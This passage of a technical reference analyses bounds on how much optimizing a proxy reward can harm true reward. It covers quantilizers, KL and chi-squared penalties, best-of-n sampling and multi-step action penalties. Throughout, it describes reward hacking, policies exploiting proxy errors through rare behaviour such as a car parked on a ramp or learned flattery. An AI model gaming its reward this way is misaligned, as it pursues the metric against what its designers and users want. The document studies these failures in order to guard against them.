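At r = 0.5, neither bound guarantees anything unless the shift is within 30° of the proxy. At r = 0.99, the limit is 82°.

The ceilings also show how far a policy has to move before it can have a guaranteed gain of a given size. At r = 0.5, a guaranteed gain of one standard deviation requires a χ² of at least 4 under the exact bound and about 14 under Theorem 5.1. The policy would have to concentrate on the best fifth of what the reference policy does to reach a χ² of 4, and on the best fifteenth to reach 14.

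To reach the exact ceiling, the policy must make the relative change in how often it visits each pair proportional to the pair's standardized proxy reward, so that μ = μ_ref · (1 + m·Z̃). This is possible only until the visit frequency of the pair with the lowest proxy reward reaches zero. In the example with A, B and C, the policy that picks C 0.6% of the time is exactly at this limit, since it never picks A. Raising the proxy return further requires some sideways movement. In problems with many steps, the flow equations may rule out even a small proportional change.

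### An improvement that no bound can certify

Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Lemma A.3 that at any correlation below 1, Theorem 5.1 may be unable to certify an improvement on both rewards. The exact bound has the same sign as the theorem's bound, so it can't certify an improvement in those cases either. The lemma's proof uses one construction for correlations up to 0.5 and another for higher ones.

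The two-prompt chatbot described earlier is the first construction at r = 0.5. The only possible change is to give the better response to the first prompt more often. This shift points in the same direction as the true reward, so φ = θ = 60°. The mirror image of the true reward across the proxy fits the designer's information equally well and is 120° from the shift. The change gains 0.82 standard deviations under the true reward, but would lose 0.41 under the mirror image.

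One might expect a high correlation to prevent this, but the second construction shows that it doesn't. With r = 0.9 and the rewards multiplied by three, it comes to the following problem, in which the chatbot has a choice only on the first prompt:

| Prompt and response | Cases out of 91 | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, good response | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| First prompt, bad response | 1 | −9 | 0 |
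| Second prompt | 8 | −9 | −9 |
| Third prompt | 1 | 0 | −9 |

Dropping the bad response raises the true return by 0.037 standard deviations, a small gain because the response was already rare. The exact bound still allows a loss of up to 0.043, because the shift's correlation with the proxy is 0.035, far below the 0.44 needed to guarantee a gain when r = 0.9. Most of the agreement between the two rewards comes from the second prompt, where the chatbot has nothing to decide, so the correlation of 0.9 is little evidence about the one decision it can make.

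The designer can again improve the guarantee by subtracting the proxy's average for each prompt. This lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.35, but the shift now lines up perfectly with the proxy, and the exact guarantee rises to 0.037, which equals the actual gain. A higher correlation r gives a better guarantee only if the proxy and the policy stay the same. Between two versions of a proxy, the one with the lower correlation may be more useful.

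### A case where the bound finds the best policy

Lemma A.4 shows that, at any positive correlation, there is also a problem where Theorem 5.1's guarantee can be positive and maximizing it finds the best policy. In this problem, one prompt has two responses, which the reference policy gives equally often and the proxy scores correctly. Two other prompts have only one possible response each, and the proxy gives those responses scores with the wrong sign.

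In their published proof, Laidlaw and colleagues count the change for only one of the two responses when calculating χ², so their value is half what it should be. With the correct value, the shift's correlation with the proxy is √((1 + r)/2), which exceeds √(1 − r²) only if r is above 0.5. For lower values of r, no policy in their problem has a positive guarantee.

The lemma is still true, because the construction works if the proxy is zero on the two prompts without a choice, instead of having the wrong sign. All of the proxy's variation then comes from the chatbot's one decision, so φ = 0. Both bounds reach their ceilings, which are positive for any r above zero, and both are highest for the policy that always gives the better response. To get a correlation of 0.2, for example, the first prompt could come up half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The true reward would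 be 1 or −1 for the two responses to the first prompt, and 4.9 and −4.9 for the other two prompts.

Laidlaw and colleagues give no general condition for a positive guarantee, but this reference derives one from the geometry for chatbots trained on single responses. The best direction in which to shift the policy follows the proxy's variation among responses to the same prompt and ignores its variation between prompts. Some policy therefore has a positive guarantee exactly when variation among responses to the same prompt makes up more than 1 − r² of the proxy's total variance. This threshold is 75% at r = 0.5, 19% at r = 0.9 and 2% at r = 0.99. In the two constructions for Lemma A.3, the shares are 25% at r = 0.5 and 0.1% at r = 0.9, both below the threshold. A designer can estimate this share before training by sampling several responses to each prompt from the reference policy and scoring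 them with the proxy.

### When the true reward is a sum of known features

The worst-case reward can be one that the proxy's designer would never believe, such as the value of 10.6 for C in the A, B and C example. To exclude such rewards, Liu and colleagues offer a variant in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the speed and acceleration of cars, with unknown, nonnegative weights. The worst case then ranges over these weights instead of over a separate reward for every state-action pair.

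A made-up example shows how much knowing the features can help. Suppose the only features are speed and smoothness, and under the reference policy they are uncorrelated and each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is speed and r = 0.8, so the true reward must be 0.8 times speed plus or minus 0.6 times smoothness. A trained policy raises average speed by 1, lowers average smoothness by 0.2, and has a χ² of 9. The general formula gives a worst-case gain of 0.8 − 0.6 × √8 = −0.90, but knowing the features raises the worst case to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.68.

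If average smoothness had risen by 0.2 instead, the worst true reward would be one that gives smoothness a negative weight, and the guarantee would again be 0.68. Ruling out negative weights excludes that reward and raises the guarantee to 0.92.

If we set aside the limit on signs, the variant replaces χ² with a distance that measures only changes in the average features. Other changes in the policy's behaviour don't add to this distance, because the true reward can't depend on them.

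With the limit on signs, the problem has no general closed-form solution. Liu and colleagues therefore apply a whitening transformation, which replaces the features with combinations of them that are uncorrelated and equally large under the reference policy. They can then solve for each weight separately and set any negative one to zero. However, each transformed weight can be a mixture of several original ones, so requiring the transformed weights to be non-negative differs from the original condition unless the transformation only rescales each feature. The computed worst case can leave out some rewards that the original assumption allows, and a guarantee based on it could fail.

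The transformation also requires the reference policy to vary every feature and every combination of features at least a little. Combinations that it barely varies strongly affect the answer, so a designer can't drop them to save computation. The worst-case weights are easy to interpret, however. If most of the weight falls on one feature, the policy's return depends heavily on how much the designer cares about that feature, which the designer can investigate.

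### Behaviour that is new to the reference policy

Like Theorem 5.1, the exact bound gives no guarantee for a policy that spends any time on a state-action pair the reference policy never visits.

The guarantee weakens gradually as behaviour becomes rarer under the reference policy. Suppose r = 0.9 and a trained policy follows the reference policy 99% of the time, but in the other 1% takes an action with average proxy reward. If the reference policy takes this action once in ten thousand times, the worst-case loss is 0.44 standard deviations. At once in a million the loss is 4.4, and at once in a hundred million it is 44. An action that rare can have a very large negative true reward without noticeably affecting the variance or the correlation.

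The bounds can't distinguish a useful new behaviour from an exploit. They treat a better way of merging onto a highway the same as parking on the ramp if human drivers never do either. How much this matters depends on the task. With the best χ² occupancy penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, policies closed 84% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic simulator and 86% in the insulin task, compared with 16% in the pandemic simulator. The experiments don't show how much of the remaining gap could be closed only with behaviour new to the reference policy.

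A designer who wants guarantees for new behaviour needs more information. One way to get it is to widen the reference policy so that it sometimes takes the new actions. The designer then has to measure the correlation r again under the wider policy, which requires judging the true reward of those actions, and r may be much lower.

Known features can also make the worst case finite. A pair that the reference policy never visits still has features, so the same weights that apply elsewhere determine its reward. This works only if the list of features is complete. In the traffic simulator used by Liu and colleagues, the proxy depends on speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, while the true reward replaces speed with commute time. A designer who took the features from the proxy would leave out commute time, the only feature that shows what is wrong with a car parked on the ramp.

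## Which distance controls which kind of error

The exact bound is the strongest bound a designer can prove from the correlation r alone. But a designer may know other things about the proxy's errors, such as how large they can get or how rare the large ones are. Each kind of knowledge leads to a different bound that uses a different measure of distance between the trained policy and the reference policy.

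Let the error be e = R̃ − R, the amount by which the proxy overrates a state-action pair, with both rewards in the same units. Returns are weighted averages of rewards, so

proxy gain − true gain = Σ (μ − μ_ref) · e.

The right side is how much the average error rises when the trained policy replaces the reference policy. Any upper bound on that rise guarantees that the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus the bound.

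### Four assumptions, four distances

Suppose first that the error always lies between −ε and ε. Its average can then rise by at most

2ε · TV, where TV = ½ Σ |μ − μ_ref|.

TV is the total variation distance, the share of time that would have to shift between state-action pairs to turn one policy's occupancies into the other's. It never exceeds 1, so this bound holds even for behaviour that the reference policy never produces. However, the bound requires an assumption about every state-action pair.

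If the designer knows only the error's standard deviation s under the reference policy, the limit is s · √χ². This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the proof of Theorem 5.1. The proof applies that step to a rescaled residual so that the two rewards don't need common units.

Errors with light tails allow a bound in terms of KL divergence. The error is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if its extremes are no more likely than those of a bell curve with standard deviation s. Formally, with ē for the mean error under the reference policy,

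Σ μ_ref · exp(t(e − ē)) ≤ exp(s²t²/2) for every number t.

The average error can then rise by at most s · √(2KL). The proof uses the standard inequality that the average of any quantity f under the trained policy is at most KL + ln Σ μ_ref · exp(f). Setting f = t(e − ē) gives t · (rise) ≤ KL + s²t²/2. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2KL)/s gives the bound.

Finally, suppose that the proxy reward is never lower than the true reward, so e is never negative, and that e averages k under the reference policy. If the trained policy visits no state-action pair more than M times as often as the reference policy does, then e averages at most M · k under the trained policy.

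The assumptions about extreme errors get weaker in order, from bounded errors to light tails, finite variance and finally a known mean, and the distances get stricter to compensate. In the example with actions A, B and C, the error is 0 for A and B and 8 for C, which the reference policy picks once in a thousand times. The table shows the largest rise in average error that a designer couldn't rule out with each piece of knowledge.

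| Known about the error | Always C: distance | Always C: limit on rise | Always B: distance | Always B: limit on rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies between 0 and 8 | TV = 0.999 | 7.99 | TV = 0.501 | 4.01 |
| Sub-Gaussian, s = 2.15 | KL = 6.9 | 7.99 | KL = 0.70 | 2.54 |
| Standard deviation 0.253 | χ² = 999 | 7.99 | χ² = 1.004 | 0.25 |
| Never negative, mean 0.008 | M = 1,000 | 7.99 | M = 2.004 | 0.01 |
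| Actual rise | | 7.99 | | −0.01 |

All four bounds are exact for C, up to rounding, but they differ greatly for B. Always choosing B raises the proxy return by 0.498, so only the χ² bound and the cost bound can certify it as an improvement.

Always choosing C gives a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but a χ² of 999. The KL bound still holds because s is 2.15, more than eight times the standard deviation. A designer who assumed a bell curve and used the standard deviation, 0.253, for s would calculate a maximum rise of 0.94, but the real maximum is 7.99. KL grows only with the logarithm of an action's rarity, which is enough to control the error only if large errors are extremely rare.

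### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) use the cap on the ratio. A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's behaviour. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so the expected cost grows by at most a factor of 1/q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of q = 0.1, where the expected cost is at most ten times that of the reference policy. No policy with the same limit on expected cost has a higher expected proxy reward.

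Given A, B and C, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks C 1% of the time and B otherwise. Its true return is 0.94, compared with 0.494 for the reference policy. With q = 0.5, it picks C 0.2% of the time and its true return is 0.988. With q = 0.001, it always picks C, so a quantilizer's safety depends on the choice of q.

The assumption that the proxy never underrates anything does a lot of work. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, relaxes it by letting the proxy underrate an action by up to c. If the proxy overrates the reference policy by at most k on average, then

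true return ≥ proxy return − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the possible loss is 10 when c = 0 and 19 when c = 1. Underrated actions can offset overrated ones in the average, so k may be small even when the possible loss is large. If the proxy can underrate an action by any amount, the possible loss is unlimited, and only copying the reference policy is safe.

Carey also considers the opposite case, where the proxy overrates actions by at most a known amount but may underrate them without limit. The best guarantee then comes from either fully optimizing the proxy or pure imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. The worst-case return of a mixture of the two is the weighted average of their worst-case returns, so mixing can't beat the better one.

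Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game by training networks to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximize the proxy, which exploited it. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward and the proxy is how far it leans, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where the proxy can't underrate a policy and the theorem applies.

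MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Vanessa Kosoy extended the idea to Markov decision processes by capping how much time the policy spends in each state, relative to the reference policy. Suppose each state has an unknown cost of at least zero, with an average of at most η under the reference policy. The worst case puts all the cost on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor, so the best guarantee comes from maximizing

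J(π, R̃) − η · max over s of μ(s)/μ_ref(s).

The solution is usually no longer a top fraction of behaviour, because the flow equations may make that unachievable, and the best policy may have to randomize. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can still find an exact solution in polynomial time when the weights on later rewards shrink geometrically, as they do here. Like exact steepest ascent, the algorithm requires a list of all the states.

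### How a small KL divergence can hide a large error

The KL bound requires light tails, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) shows that it fails without them. Raising the probability of outcomes above a high threshold t to c/t, for some c > 0, makes those outcomes contribute at least c to the average, since each exceeds t. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the inverse of their original probability. For a heavy-tailed quantity, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. If c also grows, but slowly enough, the average goes to infinity while the divergence still goes to zero.

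For example, suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³, for every x above 1. Its standard deviation is then 0.87. In the first two rows of the table, the new policy raises the probability of errors above t to 10/t. In the last two rows, the reference error has a heavier tail, x^(−1.5), and infinite variance, and the new policy raises the probability of errors above t to 5/t. The average error rises by about 15 in every row.

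| Chance of an error above x | t | KL | χ² | Largest ratio M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁻³ | 1,000 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| x⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10 trillion |
| x^(−1.5) | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 158 |
| x^(−1.5) | 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.025 | 5,000 |

For the lighter of these tails, the KL divergence falls almost to zero while χ² becomes very large. This error has a variance of 0.75, so raising its average by 15 requires a χ² of at least 15²/0.75 = 300. When the variance is infinite, χ² gives no bound either, and only the cap on the ratio still limits the average error. The mean error is 3 in that case, so a policy that keeps every ratio below M has an average error of at most 3M. A designer may not notice that the variance is infinite, because a finite sample always has a finite variance and will give some value for r.

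Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. A model can produce any distribution over texts by sampling each token with the right conditional probability, and the KL divergence between two models' distributions is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. So for heavy-tailed rewards, some language model always has a very high average proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the original model.

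If the true reward has light tails, a small KL divergence means that its average barely changes. The designer would see the proxy reward soar with almost no gain in true reward, which is why the result is called catastrophic. If the true reward has a heavy tail of rare disasters, as in the earlier example of infinite variance, the same construction lowers the true return without limit with almost no KL divergence.

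These policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a KL penalty would increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, which could allow the true reward to improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, because once the proxy reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary responses does.

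### Light tails are not enough

They also prove that if the proxy R̃ is the true reward R plus an independent error e, both R and e have light tails, and R has no upper limit, then the best policy's true return goes to infinity as the KL penalty weight β shrinks to zero. The printed proof is circular because it assumes this limit, but there is a short alternative when the tails fall faster than exponentially. The best policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(R̃/β), up to a constant, which equals exp(R/β) times exp(e/β). Because the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward. The first favours better responses more strongly as β falls, so the true return never drops as the penalty shrinks.

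Independence is a very strong assumption. It means that excellent and terrible responses are equally likely to fool the proxy. The paper gives a counterexample to a weaker condition, in which the error merely averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward follows a standard bell curve. The error is zero except where the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and there it follows a bell curve of its own with a larger spread. Selecting for very high proxy scores then finds mostly lucky errors, and the true reward stays bounded. (The paper puts its limit at 0, but it is 1, since even among lucky errors a higher true reward helps a response pass the threshold.)

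A small change to the example makes the outcome worse. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and occur only where the true reward lies between −2 and −1. The proxy is still right on average at every level of true reward, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.80. But as the KL penalty shrinks toward zero, the true return approaches −1, one standard deviation below that of the reference policy. The KL bound still holds because the divergence grows without limit, but for the same reason it no longer guarantees anything.

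Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models that performed reasonably well at the time, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts looked roughly bell-shaped, while the shape of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous. They then ran an automated search for token sequences with very high scores. If a policy produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With a heavy tail, a policy could instead gain a lot of reward with little divergence.

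This is reasonable evidence that a KL penalty was not failing through heavy tails in those models. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the models are small and old by current standards. The search also examined the tails of the proxy rather than the tails of its errors, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Other researchers had already seen true quality fall when they optimized small reward models too hard. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors and true reward are not independent.

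A different objection concerns the reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit is unreliable for advanced agents if the reference is a model that predicts a trusted policy, such as a pretrained language model, rather than the trusted policy itself. A predictor that is unsure what a trusted person would do has to give some probability to things that person would never do. If it gives one of them a probability of 0.001, a KL limit of about 6.9 nats still allows the agent to do it every time.

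### Chi-squared preference optimization

In language-model training, the proxy is usually a model trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy, to predict which response they prefer. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) uses χ² to limit the damage when the comparisons cover some kinds of responses poorly.

Chi-squared preference optimization modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. Let z be the ratio π/π_ref of the probabilities that the two policies give a response. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy satisfies a simple relation: the reward of each response equals β · ln z plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The ratios therefore encode a reward, and DPO adjusts them until that reward fits the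 human preferences. Chi-squared preference optimization replaces ln z with z + ln z, which corresponds to a penalty that adds χ² and KL together. The χ² term protects against overoptimization. The KL term keeps every probability above zero. Under a pure χ² penalty, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and their rewards could not be recovered from their ratios.

The change matters most for rare responses with high scores. Suppose one very rare response scores 10β more than all the others, which have equal scores. The best policy makes that response about 22,000 times as likely as before under the KL penalty, but only about 8.8 times as likely under the combined penalty.

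The guarantee depends on coverage, which is the average of z under the policy in question and equals 1 + χ². (Huang and colleagues define χ² with an extra factor of ½.) With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the trained policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

J(π*, R) − J(π̂, R) ≤ V · exp(2R_max) · √( coverage(π*) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here π* is the policy the designer wants to compete with, true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, V limits the range of rewards that the policies' ratios can encode, and |Π| is the number of policies the method chooses from. Competing with a policy that has four times the coverage coefficient takes four times the data. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so with enough data the trained policy can't be much worse than the reference policy. For DPO, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered policy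 in the class, even if the designer only wants to compete with a well-covered one.

The logic matches the χ² row of the four pairs. With n comparisons, the variance of the learned reward's error under the reference policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Moving to another policy multiplies the error's effect by at most the square root of the coverage.

Instead of a known correlation, the method assumes that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is a fixed function of the difference in true reward. It also assumes that the class of policies includes the one that is best for the true reward under the combined penalty. Under these assumptions, all the error comes from having too little data. If the people who compare responses systematically prefer flattering answers to correct ones, the method will treat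 flattery as part of the true reward, and no amount of data will correct it.

The factor exp(2R_max) is also a practical obstacle, since it is about 7 when R_max is 1 and about 22,000 when R_max is 5. Huang and colleagues say it is intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The best β also depends on the coverage of π*, which the designer may not know. A default β can be set without knowing the coverage, but the bound then contains the coverage itself instead of its square root. The paper also proves that no method can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of π* when preferences don't come from any reward function, as when people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

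### The loss from a KL penalty on a proxy

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) keeps the usual KL penalty and calculates how much true reward is lost by optimizing an imperfect proxy. It compares two policies trained perfectly with the same penalty weight λ, one on the true reward and one on the proxy. The proxy-trained policy's probability for each response differs from the other policy's by a factor of exp(e/λ), up to a constant, where e is the proxy's error on that response. An error's influence therefore grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

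For bounded rewards, they prove that the loss of true return is at most

C_λ · σ_R · √( Σ μ_ref · e² ),

where C_λ is a constant that depends on λ. This resembles a χ² bound, although the penalty is KL. The reason is that bounded rewards make the KL penalty act as a cap on the ratio. If the proxy rewards span a range of width B, no response can become more than exp(B/λ) times as likely. But this cap is very loose when λ is small, as the A, B, C example shows:

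| Penalty weight λ | Share of C | True return, trained on the proxy | True return, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 85% | −4.13 | 0.98 |

Halving the penalty λ from 1 to 0.5 lowers true return by about 0.3, and halving it again lowers true return by about 4.5. The proxy improves both times, so a designer who tunes λ by watching the proxy would not see the loss.

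They also prove that averaging N reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√N, provided that the models' errors are independent and average out to zero. They acknowledge that models trained on the same kind of human judgements probably share some errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

The paper also derives the exact gain from training with a KL penalty when the optimized reward is the same one being measured. The gain equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The paper presents this as disproving the older idea that the gain grows with the square root of KL. For normally distributed rewards, however, both formulas give s · √(2KL), so the older limit is attainable and the new formula extends it to other distributions.

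The paper's experiments compared how much reward different training methods gained for a given KL divergence, on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n sampling came close to the theoretical limit, while two standard reinforcement learning methods fell well short. Because the reward was a learned proxy, this shows that best-of-n optimizes a proxy efficiently, whether or not the true reward also improves.

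### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It needs no training, and its distance from the reference policy has a simple formula. A response that scores higher than a fraction u of the reference policy's responses becomes n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. If there are no ties, this gives

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

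and no response becomes more than n times as likely.

This calculation is original to this reference. It uses one prompt, with r = 0.8 for the responses to that prompt and proxy scores that are normally distributed under the reference policy. The fourth column gives the exact worst case from the previous section, 0.8m − 0.6√(χ² − m²), where m is the proxy gain. The fifth column also assumes that the part of the true reward uncorrelated with the proxy is sub-Gaussian with s = 1, which replaces √(χ² − m²) with √(2KL). The last column gives the actual gain if the two rewards are jointly normal. All gains are in standard deviations.

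| n | χ² | Proxy gain m | Guaranteed from r alone | Guaranteed with light tails | Gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 3.27 | 1.42 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 15.3 | 2.07 | −0.33 | 0.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 3.24 | −10.7 | 0.53 | 2.59 |

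The guarantee from the correlation alone peaks at four or five samples and disappears after 21. At r = 0.5 it would peak at two samples, with a value of 0.18, and disappear after five. Small values of n do well because their χ² is close to the minimum possible for their proxy gain, which is the square of that gain. At n = 2, χ² is 0.333 and the minimum is 0.318.

With light tails, the guarantee keeps growing with n because the assumption rules out the worst-case true reward. Without that assumption, the worst true reward consistent with r = 0.8 at n = 32 rises with the proxy score for most responses and then drops sharply. Responses that score three standard deviations above average on the proxy are 1.9 standard deviations below average on the true reward. This requires the uncorrelated part of the true reward to be about seven standard deviations below its mean for one response in a thousand,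 which is far more often than light tails allow. The safe number of samples therefore depends less on the exact value of r than on whether the designer has grounds to rule out such a drop among the highest-scoring responses.

The choice of method should also depend on what the designer assumes about the proxy's errors. Best-of-4 and a quantilizer that samples from the top quarter both make responses at most four times as likely. The quantilizer has the higher proxy gain, 1.27 against 1.03, so it is better if the errors are losses with a known mean. If the designer knows only that r = 0.8, best-of-4 is better because it guarantees a true-reward gain of 0.54, against 0.31 for the quantilizer.

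General theory supports the importance of coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) measures a reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error under the reference policy, and proves a lower bound on the shortfall of any method that samples and scores responses. The bound depends on how well the reference policy covers the comparison policy, so a better selection method can't make up for a reference policy that almost never produces good responses.

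*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to measuring proxy error by mean squared error, because doubling every proxy score changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n picks. The paper also judges the result by win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats another one, instead of by average true reward. Reward hacking at large n remains a problem under win rate. To prevent it, the paper penalizes unlikely candidates with a divergence that measures how much of the new policy's probability exceeds M times the reference policy's. With M = 1 this is total variation, and with a larger M it works like a soft version of the cap on the ratio. The paper proves that in this setting the penalty does better than an earlier χ² version of best-of-n. This fits the pattern of the four pairs, since win rate is bounded and counts a disastrous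 loss the same as a narrow one.

Another remedy is to be pessimistic about unfamiliar responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses this in a simple model. The true reward depends on certain features of a response, and the learned reward errs only through other features, which matter for responses unlike the training data. Like the known-features variant of the exact bound, this needs a complete list of features.

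Relying less on the single highest score may help a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions, with scores for both safety and task success. As the number of candidates, n, grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose scores were too high. The experiment then fixed n at 75 and picked candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. Across 60 cases with ten repetitions each, no single degree of randomness was best for both safe task completion and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

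## Why limiting changes to single actions is not enough over many steps

Best-of-n and similar methods treat a whole response as one action. Most agents act many times, and a designer can keep such an agent close to its reference policy in two ways. An occupancy penalty compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. An action penalty compares the probabilities with which they choose actions, in the states that the trained policy reaches:

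averaged action divergence = (1 − γ) · E[ D(s₀) + γ D(s₁) + γ² D(s₂) + … ],

where D(s) is the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. Language-model training normally uses an action penalty based on KL, because the models output these probabilities anyway.

The action penalty depends only on what the two policies would do in a state, not on whether the reference policy would ever reach that state. Suppose a driver on the on-ramp has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping for good at each step, and training raises this to 1 in 1,000. At any single step, the action probabilities differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that the car has stopped rises from 10% to 63%. If both policies leave a stopped car where it is, the action penalty is zero while the car blocks the ramp.

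Laidlaw and colleagues use an insulin controller to illustrate the problem. The proxy penalizes insulin use, so the trained policy is a little more likely than the reference policy to give a slightly lower dose. The two policies' doses look much alike, but the small differences add up, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. The occupancy divergence is large because the reference policy rarely produces such levels. In their experiments with this simulator, no policy trained with an action penalty did better than the reference policy.

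### The four-state counterexample

Their Theorem A.5 generalizes this point. It covers any correlation r between 0 and 1, any f-divergence (a family that includes KL, χ² and total variation), and any increasing function, zero at zero, that converts the averaged action divergence into a penalty. For each combination, there is an environment, with a proxy of correlation r, where some policy has a higher penalized score than the reference policy but a lower true return.

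The proof uses four states. Once the agent is in state 1, 2 or 4, it stays there. In state 3 it can stay or move to state 4. The table gives the case r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, where the reference policy leaves state 3 with probability 0.01 per step and the trained policy with probability 0.02.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Chance of starting here | Reference policy's share of time | Trained policy's share of time |
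|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 24.9% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The true and proxy rewards both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. They agree in states where that policy spends 75% of its time and are opposite in the rest, so their correlation r is 0.5. The trained policy moves 4.2% of its time from state 3 to state 4, which lowers the true return by 0.083 standard deviations and raises the proxy return by the same amount.

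The KL divergence between the action probabilities in state 3 is only 0.0039, and the trained policy spends 8.3% of its time there. The averaged action KL is therefore about 0.0003, so a KL penalty would reject the change only if its weight were more than 254. The χ² divergence between the state occupancies is 0.028, so Theorem 5.1's guaranteed gain is (0.083 − 0.866 × 0.166)/0.5 = −0.12, and its objective is lower for the trained policy than for the reference policy. The exact bound is −0.083, which matches the actual loss because the true reward here is the worst one consistent with the correlation.

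The problem with action penalties gets worse as γ approaches 1. The construction sets the reference policy's chance of leaving to 1 − γ, so doubling that chance changes the action probabilities less as γ rises. But the agent also has more steps in which to leave, so the shift in occupancy stays about the same. The next table, calculated for this report, shows the weight each penalty needs to prevent the doubling at r = 0.5.

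| γ | Averaged action KL | Square root of averaged action χ² | Square root of state-occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 254 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 2,584 | 9.1 | 0.5 |

Theorem 5.1 sets the weight at 0.87, which is enough for the occupancy penalty at every discount factor.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof fixes the penalty first and then chooses a discount factor γ close enough to 1 to make that penalty insufficient. A designer usually knows the discount factor first and can make the penalty grow with the horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. The theorem therefore doesn't support the broader statement by Laidlaw and colleagues that almost no form of action regularization can give a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

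Raising the weight does not fully fix the usual penalty, which is proportional to KL. At γ = 0.99 and a weight of 255, the penalty exceeds the proxy gain from the doubling, but not the gain from raising the chance of leaving from 0.01 to 0.015, which lowers the true return by 0.050. For small changes, the proxy gain is proportional to the size of the change and KL to its square, so at any finite weight, some harmful changes have a proxy gain larger than their penalty. A larger weight only reduces the harm such changes can do. Occupancy penalties proportional to KL or χ² have the same flaw, which the square root in Theorem 5.1 removes.

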